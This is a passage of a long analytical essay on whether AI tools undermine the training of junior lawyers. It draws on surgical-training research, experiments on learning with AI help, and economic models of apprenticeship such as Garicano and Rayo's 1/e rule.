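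The best figures on how lawyers then spent their time come from Remus and Levy's *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), which analyzed bills sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015. At firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, document review made up 4.1% of billed hours and due diligence 2.0%. For a lawyer billing 1,800 hours a year, 4.1% is about 74 hours. This average includes partners, so junior associates probably did more document review. It leaves out contract lawyers, who Remus and Levy note had already taken on much traditional junior work by the 2008 financial crisis.

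In the same bills, legal writing and document drafting together took 16.4% of the hours, four times as much as document review. Legal research accounted for only 0.5%, which is hard to believe. One person Remus and Levy interviewed explained that clients dislike paying for research, so firms sometimes record it under another heading.

Associates who joined large firms around 2010 have now practiced for about 16 years, and many are partners. Contract lawyers did the first reading of documents for them, so if lawyers needed thousands of hours of document review to develop judgment, this generation should be noticeably worse than the partners who trained them. No published study seems to have compared the two generations, but there is no obvious evidence that standards collapsed, so it is reasonable to doubt that so much review was necessary. This is weak evidence, though, because these lawyers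 still reviewed the important documents and wrote memos and drafts.

Some contract lawyers spent years reviewing documents, far longer than any associate, and few people would claim that this prepared them to run a trial. They rarely had the chance to run one, so their careers can't show exactly what they learned. Still, their experience suggests that document review teaches a lawyer little without other work on the case.

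Remus and Levy cite an estimate that about 40% of practicing American lawyers worked alone. Few of them can have learned their trade through large-scale document review. They may have learned by dealing with clients and courts early on, or from serious mistakes, so their example shows only that lawyers can learn the job without large-scale review.

None of this is very reassuring about AI, because evidence that lawyers can do without much document review doesn't show that they can do without writing their own memos. The earlier move mostly took away the first reading of documents and contracts, but language models also do research and write first drafts, work on which juniors were more likely to receive comments. In January 2025, before today's tools, Above the Law (2025) warned that juniors might do less legal analysis and spend more time overseeing AI tools and outside providers.

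### How much feedback juniors received

Mark Herrmann, a litigator who moved to a company's legal department, described large document reviews from the inside in *Why Vendors Win The Document Review Work*, an Above the Law column that seems to date from the early 2010s. A partner or senior associate explained the case to a group of young lawyers, then put a second- or third-year associate who knew little about quality control in charge. The partner running the case rarely spoke to the reviewers afterwards, and six months later the reviewers had forgotten most of what they had read. Herrmann was arguing that companies should send the work to vendors, so he had reason to dwell on the faults of reviews by young lawyers. His criticism was mainly of the first reading, and he accepted that one or two lawyers could learn a small case thoroughly by reading every document themselves.

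People can make the same kind of decision thousands of times without getting better at it. Noah Waisberg, a former New York associate, told Precedent that associates looking for clauses in contracts consistently got it wrong because they were bored and working at 2 a.m. He later sold software for the same task, so he too had an interest in this view. But the Redgrave case study also supports it. Contract lawyers there rejected documents the expert considered responsive, and they had no way to learn this from the review process.

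Drafting didn't always bring feedback either. In Bloomberg Government's *Legal Mentorship Was Already Broken. AI Just Made It Obvious* (2026), Jordan Teague, a founding partner of a small firm, describes juniors who learned by opening an old document, saving it under a new name and changing it. Whether anyone explained the changes depended on who had time. Teague accepts that the old system had one advantage, in that it repeatedly exposed juniors to real problems.

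Supervisors who neglect juniors may care about them but lack the time and resources to supervise well. In a survey by the Victorian Legal Services Board, which regulates lawyers in the Australian state of Victoria, 91% of supervisors of early-career lawyers believed their workplaces valued supervision. Only 47% said their workplaces gave them resources such as guidance or templates, and 60% had to work longer hours to finish their own work.

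AI may help juniors understand their work when nobody has time to explain it. Feng, a first-year associate in Canada, writes in *I thought AI would take my legal job* (2026) that juniors often get isolated tasks without learning the history of the deal or why the task matters. She asks an approved AI tool what a term means or why someone might have drafted a clause in a certain way, checks the answer, and then takes a better question to a senior lawyer. Gary Wingens, who chairs the US firm Lowenstein Sandler, similarly says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026) that juniors now have a tool he never had, one that will explain an unfamiliar provision or the theory of a case.

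Explanations of this kind would improve on much of the old training. They don't replace a partner's comments on a draft, because the partner knows what the client wants and is responsible for the result. Experiments have begun to test whether people who learn this way perform as well without the tool.

Surveys of lawyers give only indirect evidence about which tasks taught them most. In a survey reported by Above the Law (2015), associates rated their firms' training in communication 5.87 out of 10 and in managing people 5.09, but these ratings don't measure what they learned from ordinary work. Merritt and Cornett (2020) gathered more direct evidence for *Building a Better Bar*. They organized 50 focus groups across the United States, 41 with new lawyers and nine with supervisors, and asked what new lawyers needed to know in their first year and how they had acquired it.

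Merritt and Cornett found that new lawyers keep adding to their law school skills during their early years of practice, which supports the view that early work matters a great deal. But routine reading and writing could teach only some of the 12 abilities on their list, such as doing research, interpreting legal materials and spotting legal issues. An associate could review documents for a year without practicing others, including dealing with clients and seeing the whole of a client's problem. A training program that only recreated the old routine work would leave these gaps.

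### Surgeons who lost practice to robots

The closest observed parallel comes from surgery. Matt Beane, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared how trainee surgeons learned traditional open surgery and robotic surgery. He watched 94 operations totaling 478 hours at five hospitals, then interviewed senior surgeons and trainees at 13 more, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). The senior surgeons had picked out some of these trainees as high performers and others as average.

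Beane (2020), in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, compares open and robotic surgery through the experience of a trainee called Kristen. In an open prostate operation, she and the senior surgeon both have their hands in the patient, and she does much of the work while he guides her. In a robotic one, he can do the whole operation from a console. He knows she needs practice, but she is slower and makes more mistakes, so she is lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees get ten to twenty times less practice with robots.

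Open surgery trained people well, as Lave and Wenger's account would predict, because the expert needed the novice's help to operate. In robotic surgery, most trainees did not become competent through the approved methods. According to Beane's article *Shadow Learning* (2018), the minority who became competent relied on practices that broke with the profession's norms. They specialized in robotics early, which reduced their general training. They rehearsed with simulators and videos, and they found opportunities to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane concluded that reliance on these practices contributed to overspecialized surgeons and too few experts to meet demand.

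The same thing could happen in a law firm. If AI let a fourth-year associate handle a contract review alone, a beginner would only slow the work down. Juniors might respond as the trainees did, for example by writing a memo on their own time before looking at the AI version. The most determined would learn, but the firm would be relying on luck and unpaid work to train its juniors.

Beane also describes research by Callen Anthony on an investment bank, where the work was closer to a lawyer's. Junior analysts collected reports from software that valued companies, and senior partners interpreted the reports without them. One group ignored this division and did the analysis together. The work took longer and contained mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned how the whole valuation worked. They also discovered that different software packages sometimes gave valuations of the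 same company that differed by billions of dollars, which the bank might otherwise have missed.

The comparison with surgery fails in two ways. A surgical robot needs a surgeon to operate it, so trainees who want to use one must learn the skill. Legal AI does the first reading or draft itself, and future lawyers may not need to be good at everything it does. The surgical trainees Beane studied also lost practice at the central skill of their profession, whereas an associate who reviews fewer documents loses practice at a task that trial lawyers eventually stop doing. Research and drafting are closer to the surgical case, because senior lawyers still use those skills.

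The problem in surgery may also have come partly from the transition to a new technique. Beane's 2017 thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, suggests that breaking the rules to make a new technique work matters most in its first ten to twenty years. Senior people may not yet know how to teach a new tool. *Moving Violations*, a 20-month study of staff at five primary care sites, found that experienced workers trained newcomers well in established practices, but that this model ran into trouble with new tools the experienced workers had not mastered either. Similarly, a partner may be very good at teaching an associate to read a contract but not know how to teach her to check an AI summary of it.

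Law has an advantage over surgery in training because a partner can discard a trainee's memo if the AI's version is better, while a surgeon can't discard a trainee's operation and use a robot's instead. The associate writes the memo without AI, the tool produces another version, and the partner explains the differences before anything goes to the client. This adds no risk for the client as long as the deadline allows time for it. The firm has to pay for the associate's hours and the partner's, which cost more.

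## What studies show about learning with AI help

An associate who lets AI write the first draft of a memo might understand the law less well afterwards because she has done less of the thinking, or better if the tool explains the cases more clearly than the judges did. Researchers test this by letting some people use AI for a task, then taking it away and comparing their performance with that of people who never had it. Most of these trials have used school pupils, college students or programmers. One used law students doing work much like a junior associate's research memo, and the professors who ran it got the opposite of the result they had predicted.

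### The Minnesota trial

Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, four law professors at the University of Minnesota, published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* in April 2026. Schwarcz had worked on the two earlier trials with law students that measured how much time AI saves. For the new trial, the professors recruited about 100 second- and third-year students in the fall of 2025 and randomly divided them into two groups. The AI group used Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models, at the start of the project. The control group could not use AI until the end.

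Each student played an associate whose partner has emailed a question about servitudes on personal property. These are restrictions that stay attached to a thing when somebody sells it, such as a manufacturer's limit on how later owners may use a machine. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four tasks:

| Task | Time limit | AI group | Control group |
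|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo that combines five legal sources into one rule with its exceptions | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's facts, with the first memo at hand | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview, Schwarcz explains that the professors required the AI group to upload the sources and ask Gemini for a synthesis. The students then had to read the sources themselves, check the synthesis against them, and ask Gemini about anything unclear. Both groups could earn more money by doing well.

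Research outside law had suggested that people who use AI engage less with their material. The professors therefore predicted, and registered in advance, that the AI group would write better first memos but understand the law less well and struggle to apply it alone.

AI improved students' first memos by 50% to 70%, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The average student ranked at the 71st percentile for quality with AI and at the 25th without it. The two groups did about equally well on the closed-book questions, averaging 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers out of six. The AI group did better than the control group on the third task. Neither group had AI for that task, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *To AI or not to AI…* (2026).

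When the professors compared students whose first memos were equally good, the AI group's advantage on the third task disappeared. Schwarcz concludes that the AI group did better because AI had helped them understand the rules, and they kept that understanding when they no longer had the tool.

The AI group's higher scores on the third task could also have come from better notes. Students had their own first memos in front of them, and the AI group's memos were much better, which could have helped even if its members understood the law no better than the others did. Comparing students with equally good first memos can't rule this out, because a good memo is both a sign of understanding and useful to consult. The closed-book questions were the only test without notes, and the groups did equally well on them. Six questions may be too few to detect a modest difference, though, so Schwarcz could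 still be right. The distinction matters a lot for judging how much an associate has learned, but hardly at all to a partner who only wants a sound second memo, since associates keep their notes.

In the comments on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a reader raised a different objection. The reader argued that students without AI could not properly absorb the sources and write a memo in 75 minutes, so the professors had compared AI with hurried reading. Schwarcz replied that the sources came to 12 pages and fewer than 5,000 words, that the memo needed only about 750 words, and that the professors had tested the time limit beforehand. The control group took 69.46 minutes on average, which he considers a sign that it had enough time. But since nobody could take longer than 75 minutes, the average could also mean that many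 students ran up against the limit. He acknowledged that the professors don't know how much of the time students spent reading.

Schwarcz is right that lawyers often work to tight deadlines. But the objection still narrows the finding, because AI may help most with an unfamiliar subject when there isn't time to read about it carefully.

### Revising with AI

For the last task, everyone had 20 minutes to improve the second memo with Gemini. Weak memos got better, with the lowest-scoring ones gaining nearly two points, but strong memos tended to get worse, and some of the best lost as many as eight points.

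Schwarcz can only speculate about the cause. By then the students had been working for more than two hours and had little time left. In his experience, AI revisions shift the wording slightly and make a careful passage less precise. Writers can easily miss this because they read what they meant into the new version. The professors now advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or in a great hurry, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Junior associates are often both, so they may find this advice hard to follow.

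Some of the pattern may have nothing to do with AI. Any single grade is partly luck, so memos with very high or very low grades tend to score closer to the average when somebody grades them again. The trial had no group that revised its memos without AI, which would have shown how much of the change came from this effect. Its evidence that AI harms good drafts is therefore weaker than its evidence about the earlier tasks.

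### Trials in which AI users did worse

Outside law, several teams found the harm the Minnesota professors had expected. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those who learned with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and did not save significant time. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which, if scores followed a bell curve, would place the average developer who learned with AI at about the 23rd percentile of those who learned without it. Developers who delegated the work to AI had the lowest scores.

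Liu and colleagues (2026) ran trials with a total of 1,222 participants. After the researchers removed the AI assistant, people who had used it solved 57% of the problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics lessons in Turkish high schools. Pupils who practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. These pupils also did better in practice but scored about the same on the exam as those who had practiced without AI, so a teacher who looked only at the practice work would have wrongly concluded that both chatbots were helping pupils learn.

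### A gain that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit that lasted beyond the first session. In the spring of 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half the students could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and about 70% of that half did. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they returned for an unannounced longer test and a second unannounced essay, also without AI. Hardly anyone had looked up the topic between sessions.

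Students without access to AI got 56.3% of the answers right on the first test, and access to AI raised this by 7.2 percentage points. A week later, students without access got 50.0% right, and the gain from AI was 3.9 points. These gains were 0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st and 58th percentiles. The later gain is less certain, because a difference that large in either direction would turn up by chance about once in 15 such trials if AI had no effect. The group that had used AI also wrote somewhat better unaided essays, with similar uncertainty.

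Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for 17% to 22% of the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

Contractor and Reyes also read the students' ChatGPT conversations. Most users (61%) worked with the tool, mainly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work for them and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work handed in much better first essays than the control group, by 1.5 standard deviations, but this advantage was gone a week later, as one would expect if they had learned little from an essay they didn't write. But 9% of the users is only six or seven students. In the July version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes had put 32% of users in this category, so the result also depends on how people interpret the conversations.

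The paper compares the Middlebury result with 14 earlier studies, in which AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: 0.08 to 0.29). The harmful results are therefore not typical of the research. However, many experiments in this field use tutoring systems that researchers or teachers have adapted for learning. A law firm's drafting tool is more like the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish schools, because its purpose is to produce the work.

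### Explanations, time and what the test measured

The best-supported explanation for the different results is that people used the tool differently. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave everyone the same AI but steered some learners toward using it as a tutor, for example with a prompt that held back answers or a requirement to take notes. The steering raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations in four experiments and made no clear difference in the other two. In one of those two, students given written guidance pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better on their exams.

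Comparisons within the other trials support this. In Liu and colleagues' trials, participants who asked for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who asked for answers. Shen and Tamkin's developers did better if they asked the assistant to explain its code. These comparisons are weaker evidence, since people who ask for hints may already be keener to learn. The Minnesota students did not choose how to use the AI. Their instructions required them to read the sources and question the answer, which may be why they did so well. Associates working to a deadline have no such instructions unless their firm provides them.

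Time spent on the task also matters. Both groups at Middlebury had 35 minutes and used nearly all of it, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Some people stop early when they are allowed to. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) on Chinese secondary students, in which AI users as a group scored lower in exams. The loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while users who spent as long on it as students without AI scored just as well.

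A law firm usually buys AI to save time. If a contract review takes 20 hours instead of 100, the associate spends 80 fewer hours working with the contracts, so the Middlebury result, which came from equal study time, doesn't apply. It would apply better if the firm let her spend some of those hours reading the contracts and asking the tool about them. But lost time can't fully explain why people learn less with AI, because the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less even though they saved little time.

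The researchers also tested different things. The Middlebury students took a test on a topic that AI had explained to them. In the Turkish schools, AI solved mathematics problems for pupils, who then had to solve similar problems alone in an exam. It isn't surprising that a good explanation helps people remember facts, or that having a problem solved for you is poor practice at solving one. Shen and Tamkin's result fits this pattern less well, because AI could have explained the programming library to the developers just as it explained carbon capture to the students.

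The same distinction applies to legal work. An associate who reads an AI summary of the refrigeration engineer's deposition and asks a few good questions about it may know the testimony very well by the afternoon, but she hasn't practiced noticing when a witness changes his story, as the engineer does on page 241.

In the Minnesota trial, the AI group used Gemini to help work out a rule from five sources, but the professors never gave those students five new sources to work through alone. The students learned about servitudes at least as well as the control group, but the trial didn't test whether they learned as much about how to work out a rule from a set of cases, which a junior associate has to do for every new subject. Schwarcz would probably agree that this is the more important skill. He told the American Arbitration Association that his students will forget most of the contract and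 tort law he teaches them, and that his main aim is to develop their ability to learn it.

### Hours in a trial and years in practice

The Minnesota trial lasted less than three hours and covered one subject, so it could have missed effects that build up over years. An associate who writes a memo a week will have written about 150 after three years. AI might help her understand each subject slightly better but give her less practice at working out rules for herself. A short trial could detect the first effect, but the second might be too small to notice in any single memo and still leave her a much weaker lawyer after 150. Short trials could also overstate the harm, because some of it may come from people who are new to a tool and use it badly, and they might improve with experience.

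Schwarcz accepts that the trial can't show what AI does to skills in the long run, which he considers the biggest risk, and says a differently designed experiment might well have produced the harm he predicted. He bans AI in his first-year classes and sets exams in which students have no way to use it, but admits he has no data to support this rule either.

Longer studies exist, but it is harder to tell what caused their results. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a ten-week study by Jošt and colleagues of 32 undergraduates learning React, a tool for building websites. Students who relied more on AI gained less skill. AI may have held them back, or struggling students may have turned to it more often. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found evidence consistent with customer support agents learning from the AI they worked with.

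Ordinary records of performance don't isolate AI's effect on skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compared students' scores on assignments, where AI was available, with their scores in supervised exams, where it was not. The assignment scores were much higher, but exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the comparison could not show that AI caused the gap. A firm would face the same difficulty if an associate wrote excellent memos with AI but answered questions poorly in meetings, because she might depend too much on the tool or might just be nervous.

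A convincing trial would randomly assign new associates at several firms to different rules on AI, keep the rules in place for two or three years, and then give everyone the same work to do unaided. Schwarcz thinks a trial with practicing lawyers would need around 100 of them, and he has not yet found the money to pay that many for even three hours. Firms would also have to agree to train their own staff under randomly assigned rules, and the tools would have changed several times before the results came in.

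### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* distinguishes skills people already have from those they are still developing. A partner who stops writing research memos may lose some of her ability, while a first-year associate who uses AI for them from the start may never develop it. People often call both "deskilling", but evidence about one doesn't establish whether the other is happening.

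There are signs that experts can lose skills. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that found a pattern consistent with deskilling among endoscopists, doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera, after they had used AI routinely. These doctors had learned to do the examination without AI, and practice might restore what they had lost. A law partner in the same position can also still remember what a good memo looks like and compare the AI's version with it. Schwarcz therefore expects AI to pose less of a risk to senior lawyers, and expects them to get more out of it because much of their job is already judging other people's drafts.

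A second trial in law gives this some support. Autor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI drafting assistant with patent lawyers. According to Contractor and Reyes, senior lawyers who had used it did better work afterwards without it, but junior lawyers did not. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor), which appears to be the trial's registration, describes a tool that drafts and critiques patent claims, the part of a patent that defines what it protects, and mentions training in how to use the tool. Perhaps the senior lawyers could see why the assistant's wording was better than their own, while the juniors only saw that it was different. The juniors did not get worse, so the result isn't evidence of harm, but it does suggest that a tool experts learn from may not teach beginners.

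It is also harder to notice that someone never learned a skill than that they have lost one. If a partner's memos get worse, her colleagues can compare them with her old ones. An associate who has always worked with AI has no memos from before she used it, so the firm would have to compare her with people who trained without it. Those people are still easy to find, but in ten years the only ones left may have so much more experience that the comparison would be unfair.

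None of these trials covers the associate who never gets the task. In each one, every participant had the material, an assignment and time to work on it, and the researchers varied only the help. Even the Middlebury students who had ChatGPT write their essays spent part of an hour on the subject. But when AI makes a contract review short enough for a fourth-year to do alone, a first-year spends no time on the contracts, with or without AI. She is closer to Beane's surgical trainees, who lost their practice because the surgeon no longer needed them. To measure what she loses, researchers would need a third group that spends the time on something other than the task.

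## How routine work paid for training, and when AI ends that exchange

A firm that has a first-year associate review contracts that a fourth-year could review alone loses money at first, and recovers it only if the first-year stays and becomes useful. In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker explained why employers hesitate to make this investment. Most of what a junior associate learns is general training, meaning skills worth as much to other employers as to the one that taught them. If the firm pays for her training and then tries to recover the cost by paying her less than she is worth, a rival can offer her more. Becker's answer, as *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) summarizes it, is that workers pay for general training themselves, for example by accepting a low wage while they learn.

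- What a trainee pays for training = value of her work − her salary

The hypothetical associate earned a salary of $225,000 and brought in about $924,000 a year. The difference of about $700,000 had to cover overhead, profit and the partner's time with her, so she in effect paid for her training by reading contracts for less than the firm earned from her work.

Few beginners could pay for their training in any other way. According to Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, a novice cannot afford an expert's undivided attention, and one who promises to pay later has little reason to do so once she is trained. A lender would face the same problem, because it could not repossess her legal knowledge if she defaulted.

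### Why no firm wants to train for its rivals

Suppose AI does most of the routine work, and training an associate for two years now costs a firm $150,000 more than her work brings in. After that, her work brings in $100,000 a year more than her salary. The firm would recover its money in 18 months if she stayed on the same pay. But a rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her $80,000 a year more and still gain $20,000 a year. If the first firm matches the offer, it needs seven and a half years to recover the $150,000. If it doesn't, she leaves before the firm can recover the money.

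Each firm would therefore rather hire trained lawyers from other firms than train its own. If they all do this, there will soon be no trained lawyers left to hire. Large firms as a group might gain from training more people, but a firm that does so alone pays to train its competitors' future staff.

Employers sometimes pay for general training. Garicano and Rayo list the usual explanations, including that few employers compete for the worker, that rivals can't tell how well trained she is, and that changing jobs is difficult. These conditions give large law firms only modest protection, since recruiters can easily find out where an associate trained and for how long.

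Routine work protected law firms from losing what they spent on training. In "The AI Becker problem," a post on his blog Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. The firm recovers what it spends on her before she has learned enough to be worth poaching. If AI does the review, the firm still pays to train her but no longer has that revenue to offset the cost.

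### Why the training takes so long

Becker's argument explains who pays for training, but not why it takes an associate years to pay. Garicano and Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern, built a mathematical model of that delay. In their model, a partner has all the knowledge an associate needs and can teach it at any speed and at no cost. The associate has no savings, can't borrow, and can leave at any time with whatever she has learned. Neither can make a binding promise about the future.

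Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces work worth $1 million a year, and both people discount the future at a rate r of 20% a year, so that a dollar in a year's time is worth about 82 cents to them today. The argument then runs as follows, in a continuous-time version of their model:

1. If the partner taught the associate everything on the first day, she would have no reason to go on working for him. He would earn nothing, so he holds some knowledge back.
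2. An associate who leaves can produce her current output, y, every year from then on. That is worth y ÷ r to her today.
3. If she stays, she hands over everything she produces until training ends in year T, and after that she keeps $1 million a year. At time t, this is worth ($1 million ÷ r) × e^(−r(T − t)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718.
4. She stays as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means that y can't exceed $1 million × e^(−r(T − t)). The partner wants her to be as productive as possible without leaving, so he keeps her exactly at this limit. Her output therefore grows at the rate r, or 20% a year.
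5. Because her output grows at the same rate as the partner discounts the future, each year of training is worth the same to him at the start, namely $1 million × e^(−rT). His total profit is T × e^(−rT) × $1 million.
6. A longer training period gives him more years of her work, but she has to start at a lower level. Three years would earn him $1.65 million, five years $1.84 million and eight years $1.62 million. The peak is always at T = 1 ÷ r, which in this case is five years.
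7. With that length, her starting output is 1 ÷ e of the full amount, or about $368,000. The partner teaches her this much for free, because at the start she has nothing to pay with.

*Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017), the published version of the paper, calls this the 1/e rule. Training lasts longer when the parties are more patient. At a discount rate of 10%, the most profitable length is ten years, close to the eight to ten years that associates at large firms usually wait for a decision on partnership. The match is suggestive at best, since nobody has measured the discount rate of partners and associates.

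In this model, associates learn more slowly than they could. The partner could teach an associate everything at once, and society would gain from having a fully trained lawyer five years earlier, but he spreads the lessons out to get more work from her. The 2013 paper gives law firms as an example, though it relies only on anecdotes. In one, a former litigator describes 3,000-hour years spent on drudgery such as changing the dates on securitization documents. On this view, some of the routine work that older lawyers remember as training was mainly work they did in exchange for training.

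### The floor and the ceiling

AI raises the level of skill a trainee needs before their work has any value, because software can do the work below that level. It may also raise the value of what a fully trained lawyer can produce with AI's help. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo said that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing", and described the outcome as a race between the two effects.

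Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, measure the race by the expertise leverage ratio:

- Expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

Garicano and Rayo define this ratio slightly differently in another version of the paper, as the value of a graduate working with AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. The two definitions should give similar numbers, because a novice who only just outperforms AI produces about as much as AI does. Their main result is that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI whenever the ratio is above e, about 2.72. Below that, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

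This number comes from the earlier model. Without AI, the associate starts at $368,000, which is the full $1 million divided by e. If AI alone produces $250,000, the ratio is 4. She is already better than the software when she starts, so training still takes five years. If AI alone produces $500,000, the ratio is 2, and nobody needs an associate who produces $368,000, so she has to start at $500,000. Her output still can't grow faster than 20% a year, because the partner needs a reason for her to stay. But it only has to double before she is fully trained, which takes about 3.5 years.

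- Years of training when the ratio is below e = natural logarithm of the ratio ÷ r

| Expertise leverage ratio | Starting output | Years of training | Partner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $368,000 | 5.0 | $1.84 million |
| 2.72 | $368,000 | 5.0 | $1.84 million |
| 2 | $500,000 | 3.5 | $1.73 million |
| 1.5 | $667,000 | 2.0 | $1.35 million |
| 1.2 | $833,000 | 0.9 | $0.76 million |

The table assumes a discount rate of 20% and a ceiling that stays at $1 million. Falling below the threshold does little harm at first. At a ratio of 2, the partner loses only 6% of his profit and the associate finishes 18 months sooner, which is good for her because training was longer than it needed to be. The firm stops hiring when the ratio falls so far that the profit no longer covers the cost of recruiting and settling in new associates. If that cost is $1 million per associate, the firm still gains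 from training one at a ratio of 1.5 but loses money at 1.2. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, likewise warns that below the threshold the risk of collapse is greatest when these costs are high.

A firm below the threshold can still earn more from training than before. If AI raises a fully trained lawyer's output from $1 million to $1.5 million and produces $750,000 on its own, the ratio is 2, which is below e (about 2.72), but the partner's profit is $2.6 million. A ratio above e guarantees that training stays profitable, but training may also be profitable at a lower ratio.

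The table credits the associate with the full value of her work as soon as she is better than AI, an assumption that favors training. But if the firm can get the AI version for almost nothing, clients may pay only for the improvement. If the formula counts only that improvement, the partner's profit falls by half at a ratio of 2, and by a quarter even at a ratio of 4. The guarantee therefore depends on clients paying full price for work that AI could have done nearly as well.

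### Learning from a different partner

Garicano and Rayo study one expert with one novice. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models a whole economy of experts and novices and finds that automation can do harm even if every novice still has a job.

In Ide's model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill. Much of their knowledge is tacit, so a novice can learn it only by working closely with an expert, and she then becomes as skilled as that expert. Each expert needs several novices for the routine tasks that machines can't do. Since the best experts teach several people at once, more people in the next generation have their skills, and the economy grows as good methods spread.

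Novices will accept lower wages to work for a better expert, because they will earn more later. But they have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so their wages can't go below zero. Even without pay, more novices want to work for the best experts than there are places, and they can offer those experts only their work.

Suppose ten outstanding partners each need six associates, so 60 people learn from them. AI then takes over half the routine tasks, and each partner needs only three. The other 30 go to work for less skilled partners, who previously couldn't hire anyone at a profit. Output rises immediately, because machines do the routine tasks better and more partners are in business. A generation later, however, 30 lawyers have the best partners' skills instead of 60, and the loss continues because those lawyers train the next generation. Ide shows that this loss can outweigh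 the immediate gain when the incomes of people alive now and in the future are all counted.

But if AI saves the ten partners enough supervision time to take on twice as many matters, they need 60 associates again, and if they can take on three times as many, their knowledge spreads faster than before. New kinds of work that require beginners would also help. Ide thinks the early evidence looks more like displacement, but admits there is little direct evidence about where the displaced workers go. He cites anecdotal reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to have trouble attracting them.

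The model fits large law firms in some respects. Ide points out that junior associates at top professional firms work unusually long hours for their pay, as expected if too many people want the jobs. But the model also implies that beginners should accept lower wages from better teachers, and the most sought-after American firms pay new lawyers far more than small firms do. One explanation is that these firms have richer clients, so an associate's work can bring in enough to cover a higher salary and still leave the firm more in return for training.

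The model's larger weakness is its assumption that a novice acquires all of her mentor's skill just by working for him. If the leading partners rarely talked to many of their juniors, losing half the junior positions under them would do less damage than the model predicts. A junior might even learn more from a less prominent partner who has time to mark up her drafts.

### Giving beginners harder work

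Both models would be much less worrying if firms could give beginners work that AI can't do well. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, present evidence that managers distinguish between kinds of junior work. In the summer of 2026, they surveyed managers at 1,435 German companies and asked them to imagine needing more capacity for entry-level tasks over the long term. About half, chosen at random, read that the tasks were standardized, such as simple research and data maintenance. The others read that the tasks required professional judgment and independent problem-solving, such as preparing a recommendation for an individual customer.

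Managers then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring an additional entry-level employee. The average for standardized tasks was 3.2, and complexity lowered it by 0.54 points. Managers already considered human review of AI output very important for simple tasks, and complexity made them consider it slightly more important. Rost and Stephany conclude that a worker's tasks make her replaceable, rather than junior status in itself.

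This is a reasonable objection to predictions that AI will replace junior associates in general. Instead of asking a first-year to list change-of-control clauses, a firm could ask her which ones matter for the deal. In Garicano and Rayo's terms, she would start above the floor. The experiment gives some reason to think firms would consider this, since the drop was similar across company sizes and levels of AI use.

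But even for complex tasks, the average was about 2.7, close to the middle of the scale, so many managers were open to using AI for those too. The survey also didn't cover whether a beginner could do complex tasks well enough to be worth her salary. If she first needs to have read a lot of ordinary contracts, someone still has to pay for that reading before she can do the harder work. Rost and Stephany raise this question but don't answer it.

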